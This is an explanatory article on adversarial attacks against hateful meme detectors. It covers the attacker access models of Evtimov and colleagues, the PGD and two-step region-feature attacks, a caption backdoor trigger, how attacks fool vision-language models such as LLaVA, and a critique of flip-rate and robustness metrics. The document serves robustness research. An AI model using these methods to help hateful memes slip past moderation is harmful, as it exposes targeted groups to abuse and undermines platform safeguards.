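# Adversarial examples against hateful meme detectors, and how well they transfer between detectors

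## What is a hateful meme detector, and what counts as an adversarial example against one?

A hateful meme detector is a classifier that labels a meme hateful or not hateful based on its image and caption. Social media companies screen posts with similar software because they receive far more posts than people could inspect. An adversarial example against a detector is a meme altered so that the detector mislabels it but people still understand it the same way. The alteration can be faint noise across the picture or a few changed characters in the caption.

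Adversarial examples are older than meme detectors. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace them back through work on spam filters in 2004. They credit two groups with independently finding an effective way to build adversarial examples against neural networks in 2013. A meme detector is a more complicated target because it takes two inputs, an image and text, and an attacker can alter either or both. Evtimov, Howes and colleagues (2020), working at Facebook AI, knew of no earlier attacks on this sort of classifier when they wrote *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumptions*. Their experiments are also the main source on transfer, which occurs when a change built to fool one model also fools a different one.

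### Harmless parts, hateful whole

The caption "love the way you smell today" is harmless, and so is a photograph of a skunk, but together they make an insult. Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020) invented this mild example in *The Hateful Memes Challenge* to explain their dataset, because they preferred not to print its real contents. A program that checks the caption and the photograph separately would find nothing insulting in either.

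The Hateful Memes dataset defines hate speech narrowly, as a direct or indirect attack on people for characteristics such as race, religion, sex or disability. An attack means violent or dehumanising speech, a statement of inferiority, or a call for exclusion. Mocking hate crime also counts as hate speech. Insults to celebrities on other grounds and attacks on terrorist groups do not count, so labelling a meme correctly can require knowing who or what the picture shows.

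Kiela and colleagues started from more than a million images posted in public social media groups in the United States. After filtering the images and removing duplicates, they had 162,000 memes. Annotators then discarded prohibited material, and the team also removed memes with slurs, because the text alone shows that those are hateful. For each of the roughly 46,000 remaining memes, the annotators looked for a Getty Images stock photograph that would preserve the original meaning, and rebuilt the meme on top of it. Other annotators rated the rebuilt memes for hatefulness, and experts settled severe disagreements.

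The resulting dataset contains exactly 10,000 memes. Facebook AI's public announcement, *Hateful Memes Challenge and dataset for research on harmful multimodal content* (2020), gives the count as "10,000+", while *Robust Adaptation of Large Multimodal Models for Retrieval Augmented Hateful Meme Detection* (2025) gives 12,000. The 12,000 figure may include the separate "unseen" test set that the organisers used to pick the winners of a 2020 competition.

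The dataset is distinctive because it includes benign confounders, which are memes that annotators made by replacing the image or caption of a hateful meme, changing as little as possible, so that the result is not hateful. In the skunk example, a picture of roses under the same caption is a benign image confounder, and the same skunk with the caption "skunks have a very particular smell" is a benign text confounder. A classifier that uses only the caption must give the hateful skunk meme and the roses meme the same score, so it gets one of them wrong. A classifier that uses only the picture gets one of the two skunk memes wrong for the same reason.

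In the test set, 40% of the memes are hateful only through the combination of image and text, 10% are hateful through the image or the text alone, 20% are image confounders, 20% are text confounders, and 10% are unrelated harmless memes. Half of the memes are therefore hateful, so random guessing would be 50% accurate. Kiela and colleagues measured an accuracy of 62.8% for a classifier given only the text, about 53% for classifiers given only the image, and 69.5% for the best classifier given both. Trained human annotators reached 84.7%.

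### From meme to verdict

A detector first needs the text of the meme's caption. On a real platform the caption is part of the picture, so the system has to extract it with optical character recognition (OCR), software that reads text out of an image. Researchers using the Hateful Memes dataset can skip this step, because the tool annotators used to rebuild the memes also recorded the words. Later datasets often lack recorded captions. For *MemeCLIP*, Shah, Shiwakoti and colleagues (2024) collected 5,063 images about the LGBTQ+ movement from social media, extracted the text with Google's OCR service, and removed links, symbols and non-English characters.

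Where the caption comes from affects what an attacker can do. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Meme Trojan* that users of an automatic system upload only a picture and cannot type in the caption. Most laboratory attacks are designed as though they could. Evtimov and colleagues, for example, fed the image and caption to the detector as separate inputs, and in their single-input attacks they changed one and held the other fixed. In a system that extracts the caption with OCR, noise on the picture could also garble the caption, and the detector would receive a misspelt caption only as the software transcribed it.

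Next, the detector turns the picture into features, which are lists of numbers that summarise its content. Researchers have used two kinds of features on Hateful Memes. Grid features come from a whole feature map, the output of a late layer in an image-recognition network such as ResNet-152. The map covers the picture as a regular grid. Region features come from boxes around objects. An object detector called Faster R-CNN computes feature maps of the whole picture, proposes rough boxes where objects may be, refines the boxes, and deletes overlapping ones so that each object keeps a single box. The region features are the numbers it computes for each remaining box just before it would name the object inside.

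The choice of feature extractor affects security. Grid feature extractors are light enough for developers to train with the rest of the detector, and after that training their weights differ from any public copy. Faster R-CNN is often too heavy for this, so developers commonly use an unchanged, pretrained copy that anyone can download.

The detector must then combine picture and text, a step that researchers call fusion. In late fusion, one classifier scores the image, another scores the caption, and the detector averages the two scores:

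*p* = ½ (*p*_image + *p*_text)

Middle fusion joins the two sets of features into one list and passes it to a small neural network, which produces a single score. Early fusion feeds image features and pieces of text together into one large network, usually a transformer, so every word can influence how the network processes every part of the picture.

Evtimov and colleagues describe late fusion a little differently, as a small network applied to the average of the image and text *features*. The formula above is probably the accurate account, since Facebook AI, which released the detectors, describes training the two models separately and averaging their scores.

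A late fusion detector averages separate scores for the picture and the text, so it has little ability to account for how the two interact. It can flag the skunk meme and clear both of its confounders only if skunk pictures and compliments about smell each receive a fairly high score. It will then also flag the same compliment on any other picture that scores as high as the skunk, whatever the picture and text mean together. Kiela and colleagues found that early fusion detectors broadly outperformed the others, though by modest margins.

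In the last step, the detector outputs a probability *p* that the meme is hateful, and the system labels the meme hateful if *p* reaches a threshold, often 0.5. Accuracy depends on the threshold, so Kiela and colleagues recommended a different main measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which equals the chance that a randomly picked hateful meme scores higher than a randomly picked harmless one. An attacker only needs to push *p* across the threshold, and a small push is enough if *p* is already close to it.

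Evtimov and colleagues attacked six of the baseline detectors that accompanied the dataset. The early fusion models among them, MMBT and Visual BERT, build on BERT, a language model from 2018.

| Detector | Image features | Fusion | Test accuracy, Kiela and colleagues | Accuracy, Evtimov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late Fusion | Grid | Late | 63.2% | 59.8% |
| Concat BERT | Grid | Middle | 61.5% | 58.8% |
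| MMBT-Grid | Grid | Early | 62.8% | 62.2% |
| MMBT-Region | Region | Early | 67.7% | 63.2% |
| Visual BERT | Region | Early | 66.7% | 59.9% |
| Visual BERT, pretrained on image–text pairs | Region | Early | 69.5% | 59.3% |

The attacked copies therefore performed worse than the originals, by ten percentage points for the pretrained Visual BERT. All of them misclassified more than a third of the unaltered memes.

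Detectors have changed since 2020, and *Beyond Hate* (2026) divides current ones into two families. Specialist detectors put a purpose-built classifier on top of CLIP, a public pair of image and text encoders that OpenAI trained to give matching pictures and captions similar features. MemeCLIP, by Shah and colleagues, is a specialist detector that keeps both CLIP encoders frozen and trains only light layers above them. Outsiders can obtain these frozen encoders, just as they can obtain the Faster R-CNN used in older detectors. Generalist detectors are vision-language models, such as LLaVA or Qwen2-VL, that developers fine-tune on labelled memes. These models take images and text and answer in text. According to *Learn Before You Judge* (2026), developers increasingly use them to produce an explanation along with the label.

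### Adversarial examples, perturbations and limits

Vassilev and colleagues define an adversarial example as a modified testing sample that makes a trained model misclassify or misbehave at deployment time. An adversarial meme must also keep its original meaning for human users, as Evtimov and colleagues state. Otherwise, an attacker could "defeat" a detector by deleting the caption.

The condition also separates adversarial examples from benign confounders. Both are small edits to a meme that can change a detector's output. A benign confounder that replaces the skunk with roses removes the insult, so a good detector should change its verdict. The verdict should stay the same when faint noise covers the skunk, because the insult is still there.

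The change itself is the perturbation. Suppose that a meme consists of an image *v* and a caption *t*, that its true label is *y*, and that the detector *f* labels it correctly, so *f*(*v*, *t*) = *y*. An attacker who works on the image looks for a perturbation δ such that

*f*(*v* + δ, *t*) ≠ *y*, with |δ_j| ≤ ε for every pixel value *j*.

The perturbation limit ε is the largest change the attacker may make to any single pixel value. It does not limit how many pixels change, and typically nearly all of them change slightly. Evtimov and colleagues set ε to 0.1 in all their reported experiments. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a common convention that the paper does not confirm, each value can change by up to about 25 on the usual 0 to 255 scale. For captions, the corresponding limit is a number of character edits proportional to the caption's length.

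Such limits are an imperfect substitute for the judgement of human readers. A change within ε may still be visible as grain on a plain background, and altering one letter can turn a word into a different word. Evtimov and colleagues relied on the limits and describe no test in which people compared the memes before and after the changes.

An attacker may want a detector to make either of two errors. The first is to pass a hateful meme as harmless. Someone spreading hateful material would want this error, and Evtimov and colleagues give the example of an extremist group that tries to keep its posts from being found and removed. The second is to flag a harmless meme as hateful. They give no motive for this error, but an attacker might want to get a rival's posts taken down or swamp a platform's moderators with false alarms. Evtimov and colleagues tried to cause both errors in their experiments,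 pushing every meme in the test set toward the opposite of its true label.

### Five attackers

Papers on adversarial examples usually assume that the attacker either has full access to the model or can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Evtimov and colleagues thought neither assumption was realistic for meme detectors, whose builders often rely on public data and components. They defined five types of attacker based on what each has access to.

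An attacker with full access, also called white-box access, has the architecture and weights of the detector in use. The attacker can run the detector privately and work out whether raising or lowering each pixel's value favours the wrong label. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard method, uses this information. Full access is a strong assumption, but Vassilev and colleagues justify studying it as a test against the worst case.

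An attacker who has only the training data does not know which detector the platform runs, but can use the data to train a different detector as a surrogate model. Companies and universities often publish such data for research. The attacker computes the perturbation on the surrogate and tries the result on the platform's detector, so success depends on whether the perturbation transfers.

An attacker with the image feature extractor has only one component of the detector, such as a public copy of Faster R-CNN, which was not trained to recognise hate. Evtimov and colleagues devised an attack that alters a hateful image until its features resemble those of the image in its benign confounder. The rest of the detector then receives the original caption with features like those of a harmless picture. The attacker also needs a second image that makes the caption innocent. Hateful Memes supplies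 many such images, but an attacker with a new meme would have to find one.

An attacker with technical skill but no access to any part of the detector or its data must compute the perturbation on ordinary public image classifiers, using several at once in the hope that a pattern that disturbs all of them will also disturb an unknown detector. An attacker with neither skill nor access can only make changes without using a model to guide them. Evtimov and colleagues represented this attacker with random noise of the same magnitude as the computed perturbations.

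An attacker who has only the training data or only one public component has partial, or grey-box, access. Neither form includes the other, so the five attackers can't simply be ranked by how much access they have. The list also omits a familiar attacker, who cannot see inside the detector but can submit memes and observe the verdicts. Vassilev and colleagues class this as black-box access and consider it the most practical kind, because it uses only the interface open to every user. The two attackers without access in Evtimov and colleagues' scheme cannot submit memes to the detector and observe its verdicts.

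### Backdoors and unfamiliar memes

All five attackers alter the meme and leave the detector unchanged. A backdoor attack changes the detector instead. Wang and colleagues added doctored memes to a detector's training data so that the finished detector behaved normally unless a meme carried a small trigger, two dots after the caption, in which case it gave the label the attacker had chosen. Evtimov and colleagues' attacker with training-data access has a copy of the data but cannot change what the detector learns from it.

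Detectors also fail without an attacker, when memes come from a source unlike the training data. Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021), in *Memes in the Wild*, ran several of the Facebook baselines on memes from Pinterest, which included screenshots and plain text as well as captioned photographs. They scored them by F1, which combines the share of flagged memes that are hateful with the share of hateful memes that are flagged, and has a maximum of 1. The Late Fusion detector scored 0.499 on Facebook memes with the supplied captions, 0.471 on the same memes with OCR captions, and 0.377 on the Pinterest memes. Part of the drop on Pinterest may come from bad labels, since Kirk and colleagues labelled those memes by the search terms that had found them. MMBT-Grid lost more from OCR, falling from 0.396 to 0.328, and then scored slightly better on Pinterest, at 0.351.

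Detectors often mislabel unaltered memes, so a wrong label on an altered meme does not by itself show that the alteration caused the error. Evtimov and colleagues therefore counted only memes that the detector had classified correctly before the attack, and reported the flip rate, which is the share of those memes that it misclassified afterward.

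## What does a reported success rate measure?

Researchers report an attack's effect on a detector in at least four ways, and the same alteration can score 6% on one measure and zero on another. The measures differ in which memes they count and in whether they subtract the mistakes that the alteration happens to correct from the new ones it causes.

### The formulas

Written as a formula, the flip rate that Evtimov and colleagues report is

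*F* = Σ 1{*f*(*x*) = *y* and *f*(*x*′) ≠ *y*} / Σ 1{*f*(*x*) = *y*}

Both sums run over the whole test set. *x* is a clean meme (image and caption together), *x*′ is its altered version and *y* is its true label. The term 1{ } equals 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise.

Robust accuracy can mean 1 − *F*, as it does in *UnsafeBench* (2024). Qu, Shen and colleagues tested classifiers that screen images for unsafe content and take no caption. For each classifier, they drew three samples of 500 images that it had labelled correctly, altered them, and calculated the share that it still labelled correctly. Elsewhere the term usually means accuracy on the whole test set under attack, which is lower because it includes the inputs that the classifier already had wrong.

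Aggarwal, Mathew and colleagues (2023), in *HateProof*, measured the change in macro-F1. For each class, with TP the memes correctly put in that class, FP those wrongly put in it and FN those wrongly left out,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

and macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. The average matters when one class is rare. In HarMeme, one of their three datasets, about 26% of the memes are hateful, so a detector that called everything harmless would be 74% accurate but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.42.

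Aggarwal and colleagues call their results percentage differences, but do not make clear whether they mean points or a share of the clean score. One alteration has an entry of 27.66 for the detector UNITER, whose clean score is 78.51, so the score after the attack was either 50.9 or 56.8. Their abstract gives a drop of up to 10%, which probably comes from UNITER's average of 9.94 over all nine alterations on the same dataset.

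Tong, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Rainbow Noise*, reported accuracy before and after each alteration, *A* and *A*′, on memes about LGBTQ+ people. They also calculated two robustness scores, borrowed from research on video models:

absolute robustness = 1 − (*A* − *A*′) / 100

relative robustness = 1 − (*A* − *A*′) / *A* = *A*′ / *A*

The first formula is meant for percentages, but Tong and colleagues entered fractions. When misspelt captions cut MemeCLIP's accuracy from 0.743 to 0.721, its absolute robustness came out as 0.99978 instead of 0.978. On that scale, a detector that got every meme wrong would still score above 0.99. Relative robustness is easier to use, and was 0.970 in the same test. It equals *A*′/*A*, so it cannot be negative, and MemeCLIP would still have scored about 0.67 if its accuracy had fallen to that of random guessing. Tong and colleagues are therefore wrong to describe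 a score of zero as the loss of all discriminative power and a negative score as worse than chance.

### One attack, several numbers

On a test set of 500 hateful and 500 harmless memes, a detector that labels 300 of each correctly has an accuracy of 60%. The real Hateful Memes test set has a similar split, with 490 hateful memes and 510 harmless ones, according to *FBHM* (Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues, 2026). Evtimov and colleagues report a flip rate of 44% for image attacks by someone who has the training data. At that rate, the attack would flip 264 of the detector's 600 correct answers. If the 400 memes that were already mislabeled stay mislabeled, 336 correct answers remain, and accuracy falls to 33.6%.

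The assumption about the 400 is reasonable for an attack that pushes every meme away from its true label, because those memes already have the label that the attack is aiming for. It is less reasonable for noise with no direction, which can also nudge a wrong verdict back to the right one. If *G* is the share of wrong verdicts that the alteration corrects, then

*A*′ = *A*(1 − *F*) + (1 − *A*)*G*

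Suppose that random noise flips 6% of the 600 correct verdicts and corrects 9% of the 400 wrong ones, which is 36 memes in each group. Accuracy stays at 60%, although 72 verdicts have changed.

| Measure | Attack: 264 lost, none corrected | Noise: 36 lost, 36 corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 44% | 6% |
| Robust accuracy, as Qu and colleagues use it | 56% | 94% |
| Fall in accuracy | 26.4 points | 0 |
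| Relative robustness | 0.56 | 1 |
| Fall in macro-F1 | 26.4 to 31.4 points | 0, if the changes fall evenly on both classes |

The fall in macro-F1 depends on which memes have their predictions flipped. It is 26.4 points if the 264 memes come equally from both classes and 31.4 points if they all come from one.

This cancelling explains some odd results. Several entries in *HateProof* are negative, meaning the detector scored better on altered memes, and Tong and colleagues also found accuracies that rose slightly under noise. The alterations could still have caused many new errors if they also corrected old ones.

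Accuracy before and after an attack gives only upper and lower limits on the flip rate. MemeCLIP's fall in accuracy from 0.743 to 0.721 implies a flip rate of at least 3%. The rate could be as high as 38% if the misspellings also corrected every one of the detector's earlier mistakes, which is implausible, but the two accuracies alone do not rule it out.

A single ranking of the published attacks would therefore need the detector's verdict on each meme before and after the attack, which the averages in the papers do not supply. Even within one study, flip rates for different detectors cover different memes. Per 1,000 memes, Evtimov and colleagues' Concat BERT starts with 588 correct answers and their MMBT-Region with 632, and the two sets need not overlap much. Some papers also compare detectors with each other under a single alteration. *Fall into a Pit, Gain in a Wit* (2025) reports a 7.79%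 improvement in accuracy for its detector over an unmodified model on memes sprinkled with black and white pixels. That figure compares two models, and it can be large even if the noise makes both less accurate.

Averaging over alterations can also hide how badly a detector fails against the strongest one. Qu and colleagues report an average robust accuracy of 0.413 on real-world images for the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion, but PGD reduced it to 0.000. The average includes random noise, which did no harm, and would be 0.217 without it. Only the PGD result matters against an attacker who can choose the method.

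### Escaped hate and false alarms

In the worked example, the detector catches 300 of the 500 hateful memes before the attack and misses 200. The 264 flipped memes could include none of those 300 or as many as 264 of them (88%), so after the attack the detector could miss anywhere from 200 to 464 hateful memes. If it still misses only 200, all the flips are new false alarms, and the number of harmless memes it flags rises from 200 to 464.

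These outcomes would mean very different things to a platform, but both have a flip rate of 44%. Evtimov and colleagues pooled the two errors in their main results, so their flip rates don't measure how often hateful memes escaped detection. Accuracy and macro-F1 also pool the two errors. In the example, macro-F1 falls by 31.4 points whether the flipped memes are all hateful or all harmless.

Even without an attack, detectors can make one kind of error much more often than the other. Among images in the hate category, Qu and colleagues found that Q16, a widely used public classifier, missed 30.6% of the hateful images and wrongly flagged 16.6% of the safe ones. GPT-4V, a vision-language model from OpenAI, missed 14.4% and wrongly flagged 42.5%. Qu and colleagues suggest that missed hate may matter more to platform operators, but for attacks they too reported one pooled figure for each classifier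 and type of noise. Reporting the flip rate separately for hateful and harmless memes would show how often attacks cause each error, and would need no new experiment.

### Weak detectors and the need for random noise

The six detectors that Evtimov and colleagues attacked were only 58.8% to 63.2% accurate on a test where guessing gives 50%. As a crude model, suppose that a detector recognises a fraction *k* of the memes and guesses the rest, so that its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2. An accuracy of 60% then implies *k* = 0.2. Out of 1,000 memes, the detector would recognise 200, guess the other 800, and get 400 of those right by luck, so two thirds of its 600 correct answers would be lucky guesses. For the trained human annotators, who were 84.7% accurate, the same calculation gives only 18%.

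Unlike a coin toss, a neural network can be confident about an answer that it got right for no good reason. Still, many of those correct answers may have scores near the threshold, where a small change in either direction flips the label. Qu and colleagues found some support for this in their image classifiers, where images that were attacked successfully generally had lower confidence scores before the attack. Evtimov and colleagues report an AUC of 0.65 to 0.70 for their detectors, which means that a random harmless meme outscored a random hateful one about a third of the time. That is weak separation, but AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't show how many were close to the threshold.

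The problem matters most for attacks with middling success rates. An attack that flips nearly all of a detector's answers has also flipped the confident ones, whereas one that flips 15% might have changed only answers that almost any disturbance would have flipped.

A reported success rate needs to be compared with the rate for random noise of equal size. In tests by Evtimov and colleagues, random noise flipped the classification of around 5% to 8% of the correctly labelled memes. Most of a 44% flip rate must therefore come from the direction of the change, while a 15% rate is only about two or three times what noise achieves. Qu and colleagues found a clearer contrast at a limit of ε = 0.01, a tenth of the one Evtimov and colleagues used. Gaussian noise left robust accuracy between 0.945 and 1.000 for every classifier, while PGD with the same ε reduced it almost to zero for the five conventional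 classifiers.

The comparison is still not perfectly even. PGD tends to push most pixels to the limit, while Gaussian noise under the same limit moves most of them less. Qu and colleagues also applied the noise once but allowed PGD up to 100 steps. These differences are probably too small to explain a gap between nearly 1 and nearly 0, but they could matter where an attack beats noise by only a few points.

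*HateProof* has no such comparison, because Aggarwal and colleagues computed none of their nine alterations from a model. The drops in performance they report show how badly detectors cope with degraded memes, but not how much more a change of the same size would have achieved if it had targeted the detector's weaknesses.

### Small changes and intact meanings

Researchers have used a pixel limit, an edit distance, or their own judgement to test whether a change is small enough to leave a meme's meaning intact.

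The pixel limit ε can rule out harmless changes and allow harmful ones. Salt-and-pepper noise exceeds almost any such limit because it turns scattered pixels fully black or white, the largest change a pixel can undergo. Yet people can easily read a meme with a light sprinkling of it. A perturbation within the limit at every pixel could still blur the one faint symbol that makes a picture hateful.

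Edit distance, the number of characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one caption into another, has the same weakness. A single edit can change a caption's meaning by turning "now" into "not", while replacing every letter with a decorative version takes one edit per letter and would hardly slow most readers down. Evtimov and colleagues used both letter substitutions and decorative fonts. They conclude that people could still understand captions within their distance limit, but they infer this from the limit itself. They also ran a version with no limit for comparison, and acknowledge that people couldn't read any message in its captions. A platform learns little when that version flips a detector's prediction, because the hateful message is gone too.

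None of the four studies reports asking people whether the memes in its main attack results had kept their meaning. Aggarwal and colleagues state that their alterations preserve the message, and *Fall into a Pit, Gain in a Wit* repeats the claim for the noise it takes from them. Qu and colleagues rely on a small ε to keep adversarial noise imperceptible, which is more plausible at 0.01 than at 0.1.

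The sample captions in *Rainbow Noise* give a reason to doubt that every changed verdict is a mistake by the detector. One of the paper's attacks, HotFlip, is supposed to make a few character edits chosen to raise the detector's error. In the example that Tong and colleagues print, "the freedom of any individual" has become "the c4wwsPn of any individual", and the words "New mexico" appear in a sentence about trans rights. Much of the original message is lost, so the original label may no longer be correct.

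Qu and colleagues did check meaning by eye in a side experiment. They used an image generator to repaint 40 unsafe photographs as oil paintings of varying strength, and rearranged them into grids. After they removed cases where the repainting had altered the content, 17 of the 40 photographs remained, a loss of more than half. Repainting changes a picture far more than faint noise does, so the loss would surely be smaller for a typical adversarial example. But nobody counted the loss in any other experiment in these studies.

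A human check would need a control group of unaltered memes, because people disagree about those too. The three annotators who labelled the images for *UnsafeBench* reached a kappa of 0.47, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two experts who labelled 500 memes for Bhaskar and colleagues reached 0.84. If readers changed their minds about a tenth of the altered memes, the alteration would account only for the amount by which that rate exceeded the rate for unaltered memes shown to them twice.

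## How is an adversarial image computed, and how often does it work with full access?

An attacker with full access can calculate how a small change to any pixel would affect a detector's output. The software that developers use to adjust the detector's weights during training works by differentiating the detector's calculations. The attacker can use the same software to compute derivatives with respect to the pixels, then adjust the picture while keeping the weights fixed.

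### Projected gradient descent

For every image attack in which a model guided the change, Evtimov and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which they credit to Aleksander Madry and colleagues. The caption stays the same, and the attacker looks for an altered image *v*′ that will

minimise *L*(*v*′), subject to |*v*′_j − *v*_j| ≤ ε for every pixel value *j*.

Here *v* is the clean image and ε is the perturbation limit. *L* is the loss, a number that shrinks as the detector's output approaches the label that the attacker wants. For the full-access attack, the loss was binary cross-entropy, a standard training loss, computed with the wrong label in place of the true one. If *p*(*v*′) is the probability of "hateful" that the detector gives to the altered image with its original caption, then

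*L*(*v*′) = −log(1 − *p*(*v*′)) for a hateful meme, and

*L*(*v*′) = −log *p*(*v*′) for a harmless one.

For a hateful meme, the loss falls from 1.46 to 0.53 as *p* falls from 0.77 to 0.41, so lowering the loss moves the detector's output towards the harmless label.

Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a large neural network, so PGD approaches a solution in steps:

*v*_(i+1) = Proj(*v*_i − α ∇*L*(*v*_i))

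*v*_i is the picture after *i* steps, starting from the clean one. ∇*L* is the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would rise as each pixel value rises. Because of the minus sign, each step moves the values in the direction that lowers the loss, and α sets the size of the step. If a value is then more than ε from its clean value, Proj moves it back to that limit. For example, if a pixel value was 0.50 in the clean picture, ε is 0.1 and a step takes the value to 0.63, Proj sets it to 0.60.

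Evtimov and colleagues print this rule. Standard PGD differs only in replacing each entry of the gradient with its sign, so every pixel value moves by exactly α at each step, however weakly it affects the loss.

### A linear example

The simplest possible detector shows why such small changes can add up. Suppose that, for a given caption, the detector computes a score

*s* = *b* + Σ *w*_j *v*_j

from 50,000 pixel values between 0 and 1. Every weight *w*_j is either +0.001 or −0.001, and *b* is a constant that includes the caption's contribution. The probability that the meme is hateful is *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), so the detector labels the meme hateful when *s* is at least 0. The clean meme scores +1.2, which gives a probability of 0.77.

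The attacker may change each value by up to 8/255, a limit that researchers often use for image classifiers. The best strategy is to lower every value that has a positive weight by 8/255 and raise every value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only 0.00003, but all 50,000 changes pull in the same direction:

50,000 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 1.57

The score falls to −0.37 and the probability to 0.41, so the detector now labels the meme harmless.

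If the attacker picks the direction of each change at random, about half of the changes raise the score and half lower it, and they nearly cancel. The typical movement that remains grows only with the square root of the number of pixel values:

√50,000 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 0.007

The probability moves by about 0.001. Both pictures have changed by the same amount at every pixel, but the aligned change affects the score 224 times as much as the other. This ratio is the square root of the number of values, so it would be larger for a bigger picture with weights of the same size.

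The example leaves out two complications. An attacker can't darken a pixel that is already black, so some changes would fall short of the limit. More importantly, a neural network's gradient changes as the picture changes, which is why PGD recalculates it after every step. The gradient of a linear detector is the same everywhere, so a single step in the right direction finds the best possible change. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack that needs less computation, takes only one step.

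The example also shows how much the sign function matters. Evtimov and colleagues set α to 0.05 and ε to 0.1. With the sign function, one step of 0.05 would lower the score in the example by 2.5, more than enough to flip the verdict. The gradient entries are so small that, without it, the first step would change each value by only 0.00004, and the attack would need about 760 steps to cross the threshold. Real detectors have different gradients, and Evtimov and colleagues do not report how many steps their attack took. Their printed rule may simply leave out the sign function.

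### How large is a limit of 0.1?

The paper also does not state what pixel scale its limit of 0.1 uses. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the limit allows a change of up to 25.5 of the 255 levels in an ordinary image file, a little over three times the common limit of 8/255.

But image models seldom take values on that scale directly. *Why this AI thinks the xfinity logo is a hate symbol* (2025), a blog post about fooling the vision-language model LLaVA, describes the usual preparation. The software divides each pixel value by 255, then normalises it by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation. The blogger computed the perturbation on the normalised values and converted the result back into a picture.

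Many image models normalise pixel values using the averages and standard deviations of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviations are 0.229 for red, 0.224 for green and 0.225 for blue. A limit of 0.1 on normalised values would allow a change of about 0.023 on the original scale, or 5.8/255, which is less than 8/255.

| Meaning of the limit | Levels out of 255 | Score in the linear example | Probability of "hateful" |
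|---|---|---|---|
| Clean meme | 0 | +1.20 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 on normalised values | 5.8 | +0.07 | 0.52 |
| 8/255 on values from 0 to 1 | 8 | −0.37 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 on values from 0 to 1 | 25.5 | −3.80 | 0.02 |

In the example, the verdict stands if the printed limit is given the smaller reading and is overturned by a wide margin if it is given the larger one. The larger reading is more natural because Evtimov and colleagues define the limit as a distance from the original image, but that definition doesn't rule out the smaller one. Comparing their flip rates with those from a study that used 8/255 could therefore be misleading in either direction.

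PGD produces fractional pixel values, but an ordinary image file stores whole levels, so a computed value of 130.4 becomes 130. The blogger found that this rounding could undo the effect, and made the program convert the result back into a picture and test it before stopping. Rounding shifts a value by at most half a level, which is 2% of a 25-level change but about 9% of a 5.8-level change.

### Detectors that choose boxes first

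PGD needs an unbroken chain of derivatives from the detector's output back to the pixels. This is possible for detectors with grid features, because the feature map is a smooth enough function of the image. Detectors with region features use Faster R-CNN, which breaks the chain when it proposes many boxes and then discards those that overlap.

Suppose two overlapping boxes surround the skunk in a meme, and Faster R-CNN gives them confidence scores of 0.81 and 0.80. It keeps the first and discards the second. A tiny change to one pixel will usually alter both scores slightly without reversing their order, so the choice stays the same and its derivative is zero. If the order does reverse, the choice jumps to the other box, and the meme detector receives that box's features instead. The derivative doesn't exist at the jump and is zero elsewhere, so PGD can't use it to find which way to move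 the pixels to change the choice.

An attacker could ignore how the boxes are chosen and differentiate only through the ones that are kept. Evtimov and colleagues expected this to be unstable, because a slight change to the image at each step can alter the boxes and their features disproportionately, so they split the problem in two.

1. They left the picture alone and worked on the transformer, the part of the detector that combines image features with text. The transformer receives one feature vector, or list of numbers, for each box. Evtimov and colleagues put an extra vector *r* at the front of this sequence, held the caption and the other vectors fixed, and adjusted *r* by gradient descent until it favoured the wrong label. No boxes are involved at this stage, so the derivatives are available.
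2. They then altered the picture so that Faster R-CNN would produce *r* for every box it proposed. The loss for this step was

*L*(*v*′) = Σ_k ‖*g*_k(*v*′) − *r*‖

where *g*_k(*v*′) is the feature vector of the *k*th box and ‖ ‖ is the straight-line distance between two vectors. The loss would reach zero if every box in the altered picture had exactly the features in *r*.

In the first step, *r* is one vector among the picture's original vectors. If the second step succeeds completely, the transformer receives many copies of *r* and none of the originals, and the first step doesn't ensure that these copies will have the same effect. The first step can also find a vector that no picture within the limit could produce.

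Another weakness of the second step is that its loss measures how far the features are from *r*, not which label the detector gives. If an altered picture brings the features halfway to *r*, the loss falls by half, but the detector may still give the correct label. A different change that left the features farther from *r* might have flipped the label. Direct PGD avoids this problem because its loss depends on the detector's own probability.

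The step size may have made matters worse. If the attack used only the sign of the gradient and started from the clean image, steps of 0.05 under a limit of 0.1 would let each pixel value only stay unchanged or move up or down by 0.05 or 0.1. That is probably fine enough to cross a threshold, but coarse for reproducing a particular vector.

### How often the attacks worked

Evtimov and colleagues attacked three detectors of each type and averaged the flip rates.

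| Change to the image | Detectors | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| PGD through the whole detector | Grid features | 98% |
| Two-step attack | Region features | 24% (18% to 30%) |
| Gaussian noise | Both types | About 5% to 8% |

Evtimov and colleagues report the grid-feature result as both 100% and 98% in the 2020 version of their paper, but only as 98% in the 2021 workshop version. The difference is small, at about a dozen memes per detector. If the average over three detectors is 98%, none of them can have had a flip rate below 94%.

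Assuming that the memes the detectors had already mislabelled stayed mislabelled, the attack reduced the detectors' average accuracy from 60% to about 1%. It reversed almost every correct verdict, including confident ones, so the weakness of the detectors cannot explain the result. The size of the limit probably can't either, because Qu and colleagues needed a limit of only 0.01 to reduce the accuracy of conventional image safety classifiers almost to zero with PGD.

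The unaltered caption gave almost no protection, which is more surprising given how little these detectors gain from the picture. Kiela and colleagues found that classifiers given only the image were barely better than guessing, and Evtimov and colleagues describe the detectors they attacked as heavily dependent on text.

Late fusion, which averages an image score and a text score, shows how this can happen. If a hateful meme has a text score of 0.9 and an image score of 0.6, *p* is 0.75. An attacker who lowers the image score to 0.05 reduces *p* to 0.475, and the detector labels the meme harmless. Since the text score cannot exceed 1, an image score close enough to 0 will always bring the average below 0.5. Raising the image score close to 1 has the opposite effect on a harmless meme. The image can therefore decide the label even if it adds little to the detector's accuracy, because its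 score makes up half of the average.

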